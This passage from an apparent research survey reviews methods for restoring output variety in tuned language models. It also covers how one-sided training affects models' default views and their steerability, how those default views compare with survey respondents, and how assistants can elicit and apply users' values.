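Min-p sampling is meant to filter out nonsense by keeping only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 2% and the top token has a probability of 97% at temperature 1, the cut-off is 1.94%. This keeps azure and navy and removes the nonsense, but it also removes zaffre. A lower cut-off would restore zaffre without the nonsense only if zaffre were more probable than the nonsense tokens.

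In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) had real models finish a text after each token in their ranked lists of possible next tokens, and another language model judged whether each result was acceptable. Acceptable tokens often ranked below unacceptable ones, sometimes far down the list, which the researchers call a failure of order calibration. They also found a failure of shape calibration, in which a few good tokens take most of the probability, as azure does here. When they required 80% of the retained tokens to be good, the cut-off kept only a small share of the acceptable continuations, and larger models did not reliably do better.

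These losses multiply as an answer gets longer. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the acceptable answers remain reachable (0.8^20). Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that any method that only cuts off low-ranked tokens has this kind of loss if good and bad tokens are mixed at many steps. They measured the mixing only up to three tokens deep, so the size of the loss in long answers is less certain than its existence.

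This may be why min-p left most of the similarity in place in the Artificial Hivemind study. Schaeffer and colleagues give a simpler reason, that min-p may not increase variety at all. They cite an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings collected by min-p's developers. In those ratings, min-p did no better than ordinary sampling on quality, diversity or the balance between them.

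### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt can also restore variety, because it changes the probabilities that sampling methods work with. A model that answers "azure" 97% of the time can still list twenty shades, because once azure is on the list, the most probable next item is something else.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of request on 18 open models, using prompts from real users and collecting 50 answers to each. It measured "diversity coverage", which adds up the quality scores of all the different answers and divides the total by the score that 50 different answers of the highest quality would get. The table shows the results for a model picked at random for each prompt.

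| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality, 1–10 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All the answers the model can think of | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Listing doubled the number of different answers but lowered their average quality by about a quarter. Later answers in each list also scored lower than earlier ones, and on another set of prompts the listed answers were about a third as long as single ones. The quality scores came from a reward model, though. If it favors familiar text, as people do, some of the later answers may have scored lower because they were unusual.

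Listing restores only some of the variety that tuning removed. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had a language model label stories by features such as location, genre and the main character's name. When they asked tuned Qwen and Llama models for several stories in one conversation, these features varied more than with single requests, but still less than in the base models' stories.

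Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling alongside their account of typicality bias. The user asks for a list of answers with a probability for each, so the model might return azure at 0.3, navy at 0.2 and zaffre at 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also found that asking for a list gives more varied answers than repeatedly asking for one, so the question is whether adding probabilities increases variety further.

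Liu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling with two models and found that it did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request to list all answers. The table gives the diversity coverage of 50 answers. For the open-ended questions, the researchers scored coverage against 200 ideal answers, so 50 answers can reach 25% at most.

| Questions and model | Plain list | List with probabilities | Original verbalized sampling prompt |
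|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixed set of answers, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

The original prompt, which puts the request in the system prompt and asks for a tag around each answer, does worst in every row. The probabilities do not explain this, because when Liu and colleagues removed only them, coverage stayed about the same or fell, in one case from 79% to 72%. Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling therefore seems to come from asking for a list. The test covered only two models, neither of them recent, so it cannot rule out that asking for probabilities helps newer models more.

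Rewording a request for a single answer has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. In one wording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most models would write and then do something different. All five wordings made the answers' embeddings more varied. With the poet wording, the effective number of directions in which one model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9.

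The number of ideas hardly changed. The effective number rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, but the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so the unclassifiable answers could be either original or muddled.

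A user can also switch models from prompt to prompt. The best single model in Liu and colleagues' test reached a coverage of 23.8%, while picking the best model for each prompt would have reached 33.0%. The researchers trained a small program to predict the best model from the prompt alone, and it reached 26.3%. Generating the answers took two to three times as long, mainly because the program often chose larger models.

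### Rewarding variety during training

If the model's probabilities limit variety, a developer can try to change them. DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the DPO method but selects the preferred answers differently. It selects an answer that differs from the others and still passes a quality threshold, rather than the highest-scoring answer. If a model answers "azure" nine times and "zaffre" once, and both pass the threshold, "zaffre" becomes the preferred example.

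Another approach changes the KL penalty, which has two parts:

KL(tuned ‖ reference) = −average of log(reference probability) − entropy of the tuned model

The averages are over the tuned model's answers. The first part charges the model for answers that the reference model finds improbable, and the second rewards it for spreading its probability widely. Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues (2025) separate them, so that a developer can reward spread more strongly without also tying the model more closely to the reference. If γ is the weight on entropy, the optimum becomes:

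π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/γ) × exp(r(y)/γ)

When γ is larger than β, the exponent on the reference probability is below 1, which makes common answers less dominant. Suppose the reference model answers "azure" 90% of the time, "navy" 9% and "loud blue", which is not a shade, 1%. The reward is 1 for azure and navy and 0.5 for "loud blue".

| Weights | Azure | Navy | "Loud blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, γ = 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 91% | 9% | 0.007% |
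| β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 | 75% | 24% | 0.65% |

Navy becomes much more common, but the bad answer also becomes about 100 times as likely, because a larger γ also weakens the reward. The second row is exactly what sampling from the first row at a temperature of 2 would give, because the new optimum is the ordinary RLHF optimum at a temperature of γ/β. The two methods can differ on longer answers, because ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, while the new optimum applies to whole answers. The method also depends on a reward model that can distinguish a rare shade from a phrase that only sounds like one.

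*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which lets users switch variety on. During training, a line in the system prompt gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". The numbers have no meaning at first. The model answers each prompt in six different roles, and each answer earns a reward for quality plus a bonus if it differs from the other five.

The bonus depends on the embedding distance to the nearest other answer. If five roles say azure and one says zaffre, only zaffre earns it. An average distance would also have rewarded every azure for being far from zaffre. To stop the model from earning the bonus with odd or irrelevant answers, MoDA pays it only above a quality threshold, which it sets separately for each prompt from five answers by the original model:

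threshold = lowest score + a fraction of (highest score − average score)

If scores range from 2 to 5 and average 3, a fraction of one half would put the threshold at 3. Additional penalties discourage other tricks, such as switching language or writing very long responses.

When the user leaves out the role, the model gives its ordinary single answer, which suits questions such as when someone was born. In tests on Qwen3-8B, MoDA's average embedding distance, a measure of variety, was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO. MoDA's average accuracy on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points above the original model's and 7.0 above DivPO's. Part of its lead in variety may arise because it trains directly on embedding distance. The gain in accuracy may come from the reward for quality rather than from the greater variety.

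### Training on more varied examples

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model both how to answer well and which kinds of answer to give. Springer and colleagues try to teach only how to answer well. They pretrain a model on documents that each begin with a short annotation describing features such as the topic, the type of text and the people mentioned. In fine-tuning, each example has a prompt, an annotation and an answer, but they compute the loss only on the answer. The model therefore learns to write a good answer for a given annotation without learning to prefer the annotations in the fine-tuning data.

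When someone uses the model, it first writes an annotation and then an answer that fits it. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Springer and colleagues also report a better balance between variety and quality than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The main drawback is that the annotations must be included from pretraining, so a developer cannot simply apply the method to an existing model. The protection is also incomplete in principle. The same parameters produce the annotations and the answers, so training on the answers can still shift the annotations. The experiments covered SFT, and later preference optimisation could reduce the variety of responses again.

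Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that ordinary SFT is enough if the examples are as varied as the answers one wants. They measure variety with the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. Suppose people name three shades 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, while a model names them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time. The collision probability is 0.38 for people and 0.815 for the model, a ratio of about 2.1. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a higher ratio means it repeats itself more.

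They prove that a model close enough to the target distribution must also have nearly the right variety:

|collision probability of target − collision probability of model| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

The guarantee is loose, since a KL of 0.01 still allows a difference of 0.1. It also works in only one direction, because a model could have the right collision probability and still give the rarest human answer half the time.

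Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's responses to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, the ratios for all four came close to 1. For programming problems, the ratios were based on how similar the programs were. They started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. This result covers only output that the researchers' software could parse as a program.

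If SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples, this result can be reconciled with Springer and colleagues' finding that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. Their instruction data were less varied than pretraining text, while survey responses are as varied as the people who gave them.

### The methods on one prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* takes its name from a test in which researchers collected 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue". The original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and MoDA gave 40. String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings as a source of variation, gave 16. Counting shades is a useful check on the embedding scores because rewording an answer does not raise the count.

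The table extends the comparison to the other methods. Except in the MoDA row, the effects are inferred from how each method works and from its results on other prompts.

| Method | Likely effect on the shades | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | A few more shades and much more nonsense | Quality falls quickly |
| Min-p | Less nonsense, but no rare shades | Removes good answers with the bad |
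| A list, with or without probabilities | Many real shades at once | Later items are weaker |
| Rewording | Perhaps rarer shades, perhaps only fancier wording | Effect on quality unknown |
| DivPO | Rare shades become more common | Needs retraining and a good quality score |
| Separate KL weights | Shades become more evenly common | Bad answers also gain |
| MoDA | 40 shades instead of 18 in 100 answers | Needs retraining and several roles |
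| Annotations | More shades if the annotations name them | Needs annotated pretraining |
| Matching people's answers | About as many shades as people name | Copies people's mistakes too |

Asking the model for a list is the obvious choice for someone who only wants more shades. MoDA and DivPO are more useful when each user sees only one answer, or when a developer needs many separate answers of similar quality. Raising the temperature can help when the model's probabilities are already fairly even, but it works poorly for a model that outputs "azure" 97% of the time.

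### Choosing how often each view appears

Shades of blue are easy because nobody minds which one comes up. On a contested question, a developer may want to control how often each view appears as well as how many views there are. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a third term to the usual objective:

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model) − λ × KL(views expressed ‖ target)

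The developer chooses the target shares, such as half the answers for each side. If λ is zero, the method is ordinary RLHF. Suppose answers A and B in the earlier example express opposite views and the target is an even split. In that example, 55% of raters preferred A, and a β of 0.05 turned this into 98% for A and 2% for B.

| Weight on the target, λ | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% |
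| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 40% |

At the exact optimum, the new term changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the higher-scoring ones dominate as much as they do under ordinary RLHF. So the method can restore a variety of views while leaving the arguments for each view as repetitive as before.

Dierking and colleagues trained a less strict version. A language model places each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing values, and the training compares the target with the pool of all relevant answers. A model could therefore meet an even target by taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, in which case someone who asked the same question repeatedly would get only one view.

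In two preliminary runs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with a reward for choosing one side of one value and a target distribution for another value. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, so both models moved closer to their targets without matching them. Both models became more one-sided on the rewarded value, which had no target. In the first run, the probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%.

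Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose the target. Opinion polls could supply it, but the developer must then decide whose opinions count, since an assistant's users may live in many countries. Polls also suit questions of value better than questions of fact, because a model should not repeat a mistake just because many people believe it. Giving each view an equal share of the answers avoids choosing a population, but the result depends on how someone divides up the views. If the options for a town's main street are "close it" and "keep it open", half the answers favour closure. Adding a trial closure as a third option raises the share for some form of closure to two thirds.

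Running the training does not justify letting the developer choose the shares alone. It would be more defensible for the developer to publish the list of views, the target and the reasons for both, and to let the people affected challenge them. Even then, the target only applies when users have not said which view they want.

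## A model's default views and its ability to adopt others

A model with one default view can still serve people who reject that view if it adopts another on request. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. They argue that if steering always worked, personalisation would only require finding out who the user is and what they prefer.

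It therefore matters whether tuning changes only a model's default view or also its steerability. The default view is the position the model takes when the prompt doesn't request one or include information about the user. Steerability is the model's ability to adopt a stated perspective when instructed to. In controlled experiments, one-sided training changed both. The favoured side became the default view, and in the most thorough tests the models almost never chose the other side's answer from a pair when instructed to, although they could still argue for that side in their own words.

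### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can represent people who disagree. Suppose users ask whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote, in a country where 50% of people say no, 35% say yes and 15% would allow it only in local elections.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does with the question | What the developer must decide |
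|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions in every answer | Which positions are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from whatever perspective the prompt specifies | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Says no in 50% of its answers, yes in 35% and "local elections only" in 15% | Whose opinions to match |

In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it. If the window is too wide, the model creates a false balance between strong and weak positions. One remedy they suggest is to state how much support each position has. The tuned model studied by Lake and colleagues gathered several suggestions into one answer, so it had moved towards Overton pluralism without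 explicit training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to do this directly.

Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want a model to stand in for a population. It suits ordinary users less well, because each answer contains only one position and harmful opinions appear in proportion to how many people hold them.

A model can have one kind of pluralism without the others. One that always opposes letting 16-year-olds vote unless told otherwise doesn't reflect the range of views in the country, but it may be perfectly steerable. Matching the country's views is also possible without steerability: a model that produces the 50/35/15 mix whatever users say about their own values does this, but is useless for personalisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly classes personalisation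 as a form of steerable pluralism.

### Whose views models give by default

Research on default views has mostly compared models with survey respondents. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues gave language models questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel and compared the distribution of their answers with that of the US public. Sorensen and colleagues report that, in that study, alignment-tuned versions of GPT-3 and Jurassic resembled the public less than versions without the tuning. They also cite the study, among others, as evidence that many models lean towards male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives.

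Sorensen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on questions from international surveys, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The distance from US respondents was greater for the tuned models than for the base models, rising from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance between Japanese and US respondents was only 0.26, so even the base models were further from the US public than the Japanese public was.

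The distance can grow even when a model gives the most common answer. If 60% of people agree with a statement and a model agrees every time, its answers match the majority's view but vary far too little. This probably explains some of the increase, since Sorensen and colleagues also found that the tuned models spread their probability over fewer answers.

For more recent models, the broadest comparison comes from Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, one of them at two reasoning settings, which they count as ten models. Each model received every question 20 times, in English, with no information about a user. Wightman and colleagues took its most common answer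 as its view and scored its closeness to each respondent:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person chooses 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model chooses 7, the score is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. Each person's final score is the average over the questions that all the models answered.

Average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but a high score does not necessarily mean that a model understands people better. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never far from anyone's answer. On a five-point question where equal numbers of people choose each option, a model that always picks the middle scores 0.76, while one that always picks an end scores 0.60.

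Differences between groups of respondents are more informative, because Wightman and colleagues found similar patterns across models. The table gives the gap in average score between the group the models matched better and the group they matched worse.

| Matched better | Matched worse | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 |
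| Women | Men | 0.010 |

The models also matched more educated people and white-collar workers more closely. The gaps are modest for any single question. The largest, between Sweden and Bulgaria, is equivalent to about one step on an 11-point scale. The choice of questions may explain some of the religious gap, since several concern gay rights, on which most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. Wightman and colleagues also left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Many of these were on controversial topics, so the comparison may miss some of the sharpest disagreements.

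When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to have the same social make-up, the differences between countries hardly changed, so they did not arise merely because some countries have more graduates or more religious people. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well a model matched individuals. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as age, religion and occupation, raised this to between 28% and 43%. More than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model, though some of it was presumably random. A developer who knows all these facts about a user therefore still knows rather little about how well the default view suits that person.

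The models also differed in how consistently they gave their default answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek V4. Looking only at each model's most common answer hides this difference. Since the study included no base models, it cannot show how much of any default came from tuning.

A model whose default answers match people's views poorly may still serve a user who explains their own views. Describing only the user's background may not be enough. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave two small tuned models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the demographic details of 685 respondents per country from the same round of the survey. The models' answers followed assumptions about the country rather than the individual's attitudes. Sorensen and colleagues had warned that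 steering a model towards a broad group can reduce the group's members to a stereotype.

### Training a model towards one side

To find out what tuning does to steerability, Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and then asked them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede:

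- accepting authority or questioning it
- putting the individual first or the group
- wanting structure or tolerating uncertainty
- valuing competition or care
- looking to the long term or the short term
- indulging desires or restraining them

One example question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, giving twelve runs per set-up. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. For testing, they held out all questions about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics.

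At intervals during training, they gave each model three tests. Suppose that training has favoured detailed planning.

In the default test, the model chooses between the two ways of planning the trip. Default collapse means it comes to choose the favoured one almost every time.

In the steering test, the prompt presents one side as a principle, with an instruction to follow it even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. The model passes only if it chooses both the detailed plan when told to value structure and the open itinerary when told to value flexibility. Steerability loss means the model passes the test on fewer questions than before.

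In the recognition test, the model is given the same descriptions and the same two answers, but only has to identify which answer expresses the view described. Again, it must be right for both sides. This test is meant to distinguish a model that cannot identify the answer the instruction calls for from one that can but does not comply.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 on questions not in its training data. The last column shows the effect of further training on recognition questions. The bottom two rows come from a version of the tests without answer options, in which another language model rated free-text answers from 1 to 7.

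| Llama 3.1 | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the favoured side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in free text (4 is balanced, 7 is the favoured side) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Following instructions in free text (7 is full compliance) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

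(The default starts at 50% because every dimension has one run in each direction.)

Llama's steerability fell quickly. After 48 of the 1,300 to 1,500 training steps, it followed both instructions on 27% of questions, down from 88%. The effect extended to topics outside the training data. On work and family questions, the final models chose the favoured side by default 99% of the time and were steerable on about 1% of questions. Training on planning a trip could therefore affect advice about organising a job. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 changed in the same direction.

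The DPO runs show most clearly that a model can have a narrow default and still be steerable. GPT-4.1 mini chose the favoured side almost every time at every strength of the KL penalty. But it stayed steerable on more than 80% of questions with the strongest penalty (a weight of 2) and on less than 25% with the weakest (0.05). A developer may therefore be able to give a model a firm default and keep most of its steerability.

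In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues added disagreement to the training data by reversing some of the preferences. With a quarter reversed, the models still chose the majority's side by default 93% of the time under the weakest KL penalty, about as often as with unanimous preferences (92%). With 45% reversed, the figure was 70%. Exponential reweighting predicts roughly this pattern, since the reward models had learned a clear reward gap from the 75/25 split and almost none from the 55/45 split.

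The RLHF results on steerability are less clear. In the multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free text, models with a weaker penalty if anything stayed more steerable. Those with a penalty weight of 0.001 ended at 5.4 for following instructions, while those with a weight of 0.1 ended at 4.3, barely above neutral. The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable here, because the tests compared only the probabilities of the two answer letters, which together received just 13% to 41% of the trained models' probability on average.

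The same problem affected some of the SFT runs but does not explain their low steerability. Steerability was no higher than 0.9% even in the six runs where Llama still put at least 80% of its probability on the letters.

### Failing to recognise a view or failing to adopt it

The model also failed the recognition test on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller number, it recognised the right answer but still did not choose it. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal accounts for only a small share of the loss.

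The final Llama models were then trained on recognition questions for both sides, without any steering prompts. After a few updates, steerability was back above 90%, and the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. One exception was the runs that had favoured the short term, where the share of default answers on that side fell to 35%.

One-sided training may give a model a habit of picking one kind of option without making it forget what the other side thinks. After SFT, the model scored 11% on recognition, where it has to be right for both sides to succeed on a question. Guessing would score about 25%, and always choosing the favoured answer would score zero. The model scored well below guessing, so it often chose the favoured answer even when asked which answer expressed the opposite view. If this was a habit, recognition training did not necessarily remind the model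 of views it had forgotten.

The free-text results support the same conclusion. When instructed to take the disfavoured side, the model still gave answers that leaned towards it, but their average score fell from 6.3 before training to 5.1 after. Training made the model worse at arguing for that view but did not remove its ability to do so.

In a smaller experiment, Dierking and colleagues selected political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree, and trained Llama towards one group or the other. Its steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though its recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the fall. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, above its starting level.

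Recognition training therefore looks useful whatever the explanation. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery does not prove that lost recognition caused the loss of steerability. They also note that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two very similar tasks. Steering the repaired models differently could test this, for example by having a user mention their values in passing, several messages before asking for advice.

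### Evidence from ordinary tuning

Commercial tuning differs from these experiments in ways that could make the loss smaller. Dierking and colleagues trained each model towards one side of one dimension, using multiple-choice questions, and ran each set-up once. A developer trains for many aims at once, including following instructions, and much of the data has nothing to do with contested values. Dierking and colleagues say their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models. OpenAI had also already tuned GPT-4.1 mini before the experiment, so the results for that model show the effect of additional one-sided training on a finished assistant.

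Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, finds that current instruction-tuning techniques make models harder to steer towards people's subjective judgements and reduce variety on questions with many valid answers. Base models did better on both counts, but were harder to use because they followed instructions poorly.

Sorensen's study and the one by Dierking's team measured different abilities, though. Sorensen's tasks require a model to infer from the prompt what kind of answer to give, for instance by imitating a person after seeing a few of that person's judgements. Dierking's team told the model explicitly which principle to follow. A base model is trained to continue patterns, so it could imitate well but follow a stated principle badly. Ordinary tuning may therefore weaken the ability to infer a perspective from examples while strengthening the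 ability to follow an explicit one. Personalisation needs both, because some users state their values and others only reveal them through their choices.

The amount of tuning may also matter. Goyal and colleagues (2025), cited by Dierking and colleagues, measured how much models rely on information in the prompt when it contradicts facts they have memorised. This reliance first rose during instruction tuning and then fell.

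Sorensen's remedy is a training method called Spectrum Tuning. He assembled more than 40 datasets in which the right response depends on the context, such as whose judgements the model has to predict or what range of outputs it has to cover. A model trained on many people who disagree can't do well by learning a single set of preferences, so it has to use the information in the prompt. Sorensen reports that the method improved both instruction-following and steerability, and avoided mode collapse.

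Recognition training is a quick way to repair a model that has already become one-sided, but Dierking and colleagues tested it only on value questions with two known sides. Spectrum Tuning needs much more varied data and aims to give the model a general ability to adapt. Stance-distribution matching, which sets how often each view appears, adjusts the model's default views instead, and nobody has yet tested whether it preserves steerability.

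Researchers could test ordinary tuning directly by running the default, steering and recognition tests on the version of Olmo 3 from each training stage, using both explicit instructions and examples of a person's earlier choices. If steerability fell at the same stage as variety, a developer would have reason to change that stage. If only the default views narrowed, the model could still serve users with other views, provided it could learn what those views were.

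## How a user's values are elicited and applied

An assistant can learn about a user's values by asking questions, observing choices or reading past conversations. These methods can produce conflicting profiles of the same person. A developer can put a profile into the prompt, use it to change the model's activations, train extra parameters for it or build it into a reward model.

### Preferences, stated values and inferred values

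Suppose a user, Ana, says privacy matters most to her when she chooses software. But she accepts every cookie banner, signs in to new services with her Google account, and lets apps track her location if it saves time. Which messaging app should an assistant recommend?

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, distinguish a value, which is what someone considers important, from a preference, which is what they choose over something else. For example, if Ana chooses one app over another, that is a preference. If she says "Privacy matters most to me", that is a stated value. If someone else concludes from her behaviour that she cares most about convenience, that is an inferred value.

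Inferring people's values from what they do is uncertain because a choice can have several explanations. For *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave 100 people 30 tasks designed to bring out values that the instructions did not mention. In one task, similar to Ana's case, people decided whether to pay more to buy from a retailer that protects privacy. In another, about three quarters chose a farmers' market fruit basket that cost 11% more than a chain store's. They may have wanted to support local business or expected fresher fruit.

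Ana's record does not even prove that she gives convenience more weight than privacy. Suppose a unit of privacy matters three times as much to her as a unit of convenience. If rejecting cookies gains her 1 unit of privacy and costs her 4 of convenience, she will still accept them, because 3 × 1 is less than 4. In general, picking the convenient option shows only that:

weight on privacy × privacy gained < weight on convenience × convenience lost

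A long history of small choices is therefore weak evidence of what she would do with her medical records. Her choices may also reflect a mistaken belief about what the apps collect, or she may have said what she thought sounded responsible. An assistant should respond differently in each case, for example by telling her what an app collects if she does not know.

Researchers also disagree about what a profile is for. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, measure how well a model predicts a user's decisions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, want answers to reflect the user's value priorities and say that predicting choices is not their goal. If Ana says she values privacy over convenience but usually chooses the convenient app, an assistant built to predict her choices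 would recommend that app, while one built to reflect her stated priorities would recommend the private one.

### Ways to build a value profile

The Portrait Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, describes people and asks respondents how similar each one is to them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The revised version has 57 descriptions, three for each of 19 values such as tradition, achievement and personal security. A value's raw score is the average of its three ratings. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so researchers subtract each person's average across all values from their raw scores. If Ana rates the three descriptions of personal security 6, 5 and 5, her raw score is 5.3. If her average across all values is 4.1, her adjusted score for security is 5.3 − 4.1, or +1.2.

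Privacy is not one of the 19 values, so Ana's concern about privacy would probably appear partly as personal security and partly as independence. Her profile might not distinguish her from someone who worries about burglars.

The World Values Survey covers more specific subjects, including religion, immigration and science. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses 226 of its items, and each respondent answered about 130 of them. It turns each item into opposing statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its denial, so mild and strong agreement usually count the same.

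People also tire during long questionnaires and start to answer less carefully. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) uses a 120-item test that takes 10 to 20 minutes. The test measures personality traits, which differ from values. For example, a disorganised person may value order.

**Choices between two answers.** A system can show Ana pairs of recommendations, record which she picks, and fit a reward to her choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as RLHF does for a pool of raters. Each choice takes one click, but the system needs many because people choose inconsistently. In a synthetic test of food preferences that Xu and colleagues use, the simulated users choose so randomly that even a method given their exact tastes could predict only 66% of their choices. A choice also reflects every difference between the options, so if the recommendation for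 the convenient app is shorter and friendlier, Ana may pick it for its style.

**Questions written by a model.** Li and colleagues have a language model question the user. Their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), aims to minimise:

α × effort for the user + β × disagreement between predicted and actual decisions

The weights α and β set how much effort a better prediction is worth. GPT-4 wrote questions of three kinds, taking the user's earlier answers into account. For Ana, they might be:

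- a test case, such as "This map app is fast and free but sells your location history. Would you install it?"
- a yes/no question, such as "Would you pay for an app that collects no data?"
- an open question, such as "When have you given up convenience to keep something private?"

The study had 388 participants and covered which articles people want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent five minutes answering questions, labelling examples or writing a description of what they wanted. People generally found the test cases and yes/no questions less demanding than writing a description.

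Descriptions can be wrong even on simple matters. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Ana's statement about privacy may likewise hold only for the cases she had in mind. GATE could uncover the exceptions, but only if its questions cover the right trade-off. If Ana never has to choose between privacy and convenience, GATE will record only that she values privacy.

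**Past ratings summarised in words.** A system can also use judgements the person has already made. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) give a language model some of a person's ratings, such as whether certain comments are toxic, and have it write a description of values that would explain them. Another model receives only this description and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers train only the predicting model, partly to keep the descriptions readable.

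To measure how useful a description is, they compare this model with one that has no information about the person:

information in the profile = average loss without it − average loss with it

The loss is −log of the probability the model gave the person's actual rating. If the description raises that probability from 50% to 60%, the gain on that rating is log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18.

Summarising past ratings takes no extra effort from the user, but it loses detail, and a neat explanation of the ratings may be false. For example, every choice Ana has made fits "values convenience", but also fits "does not know what data apps collect".

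Sorensen's team also selects a few descriptions from 100 candidates and assigns each person the one that best predicts their ratings, so the system does not need a separate description for everyone. This could ease concerns, which Ana would presumably share, about inferring detailed profiles of individuals.

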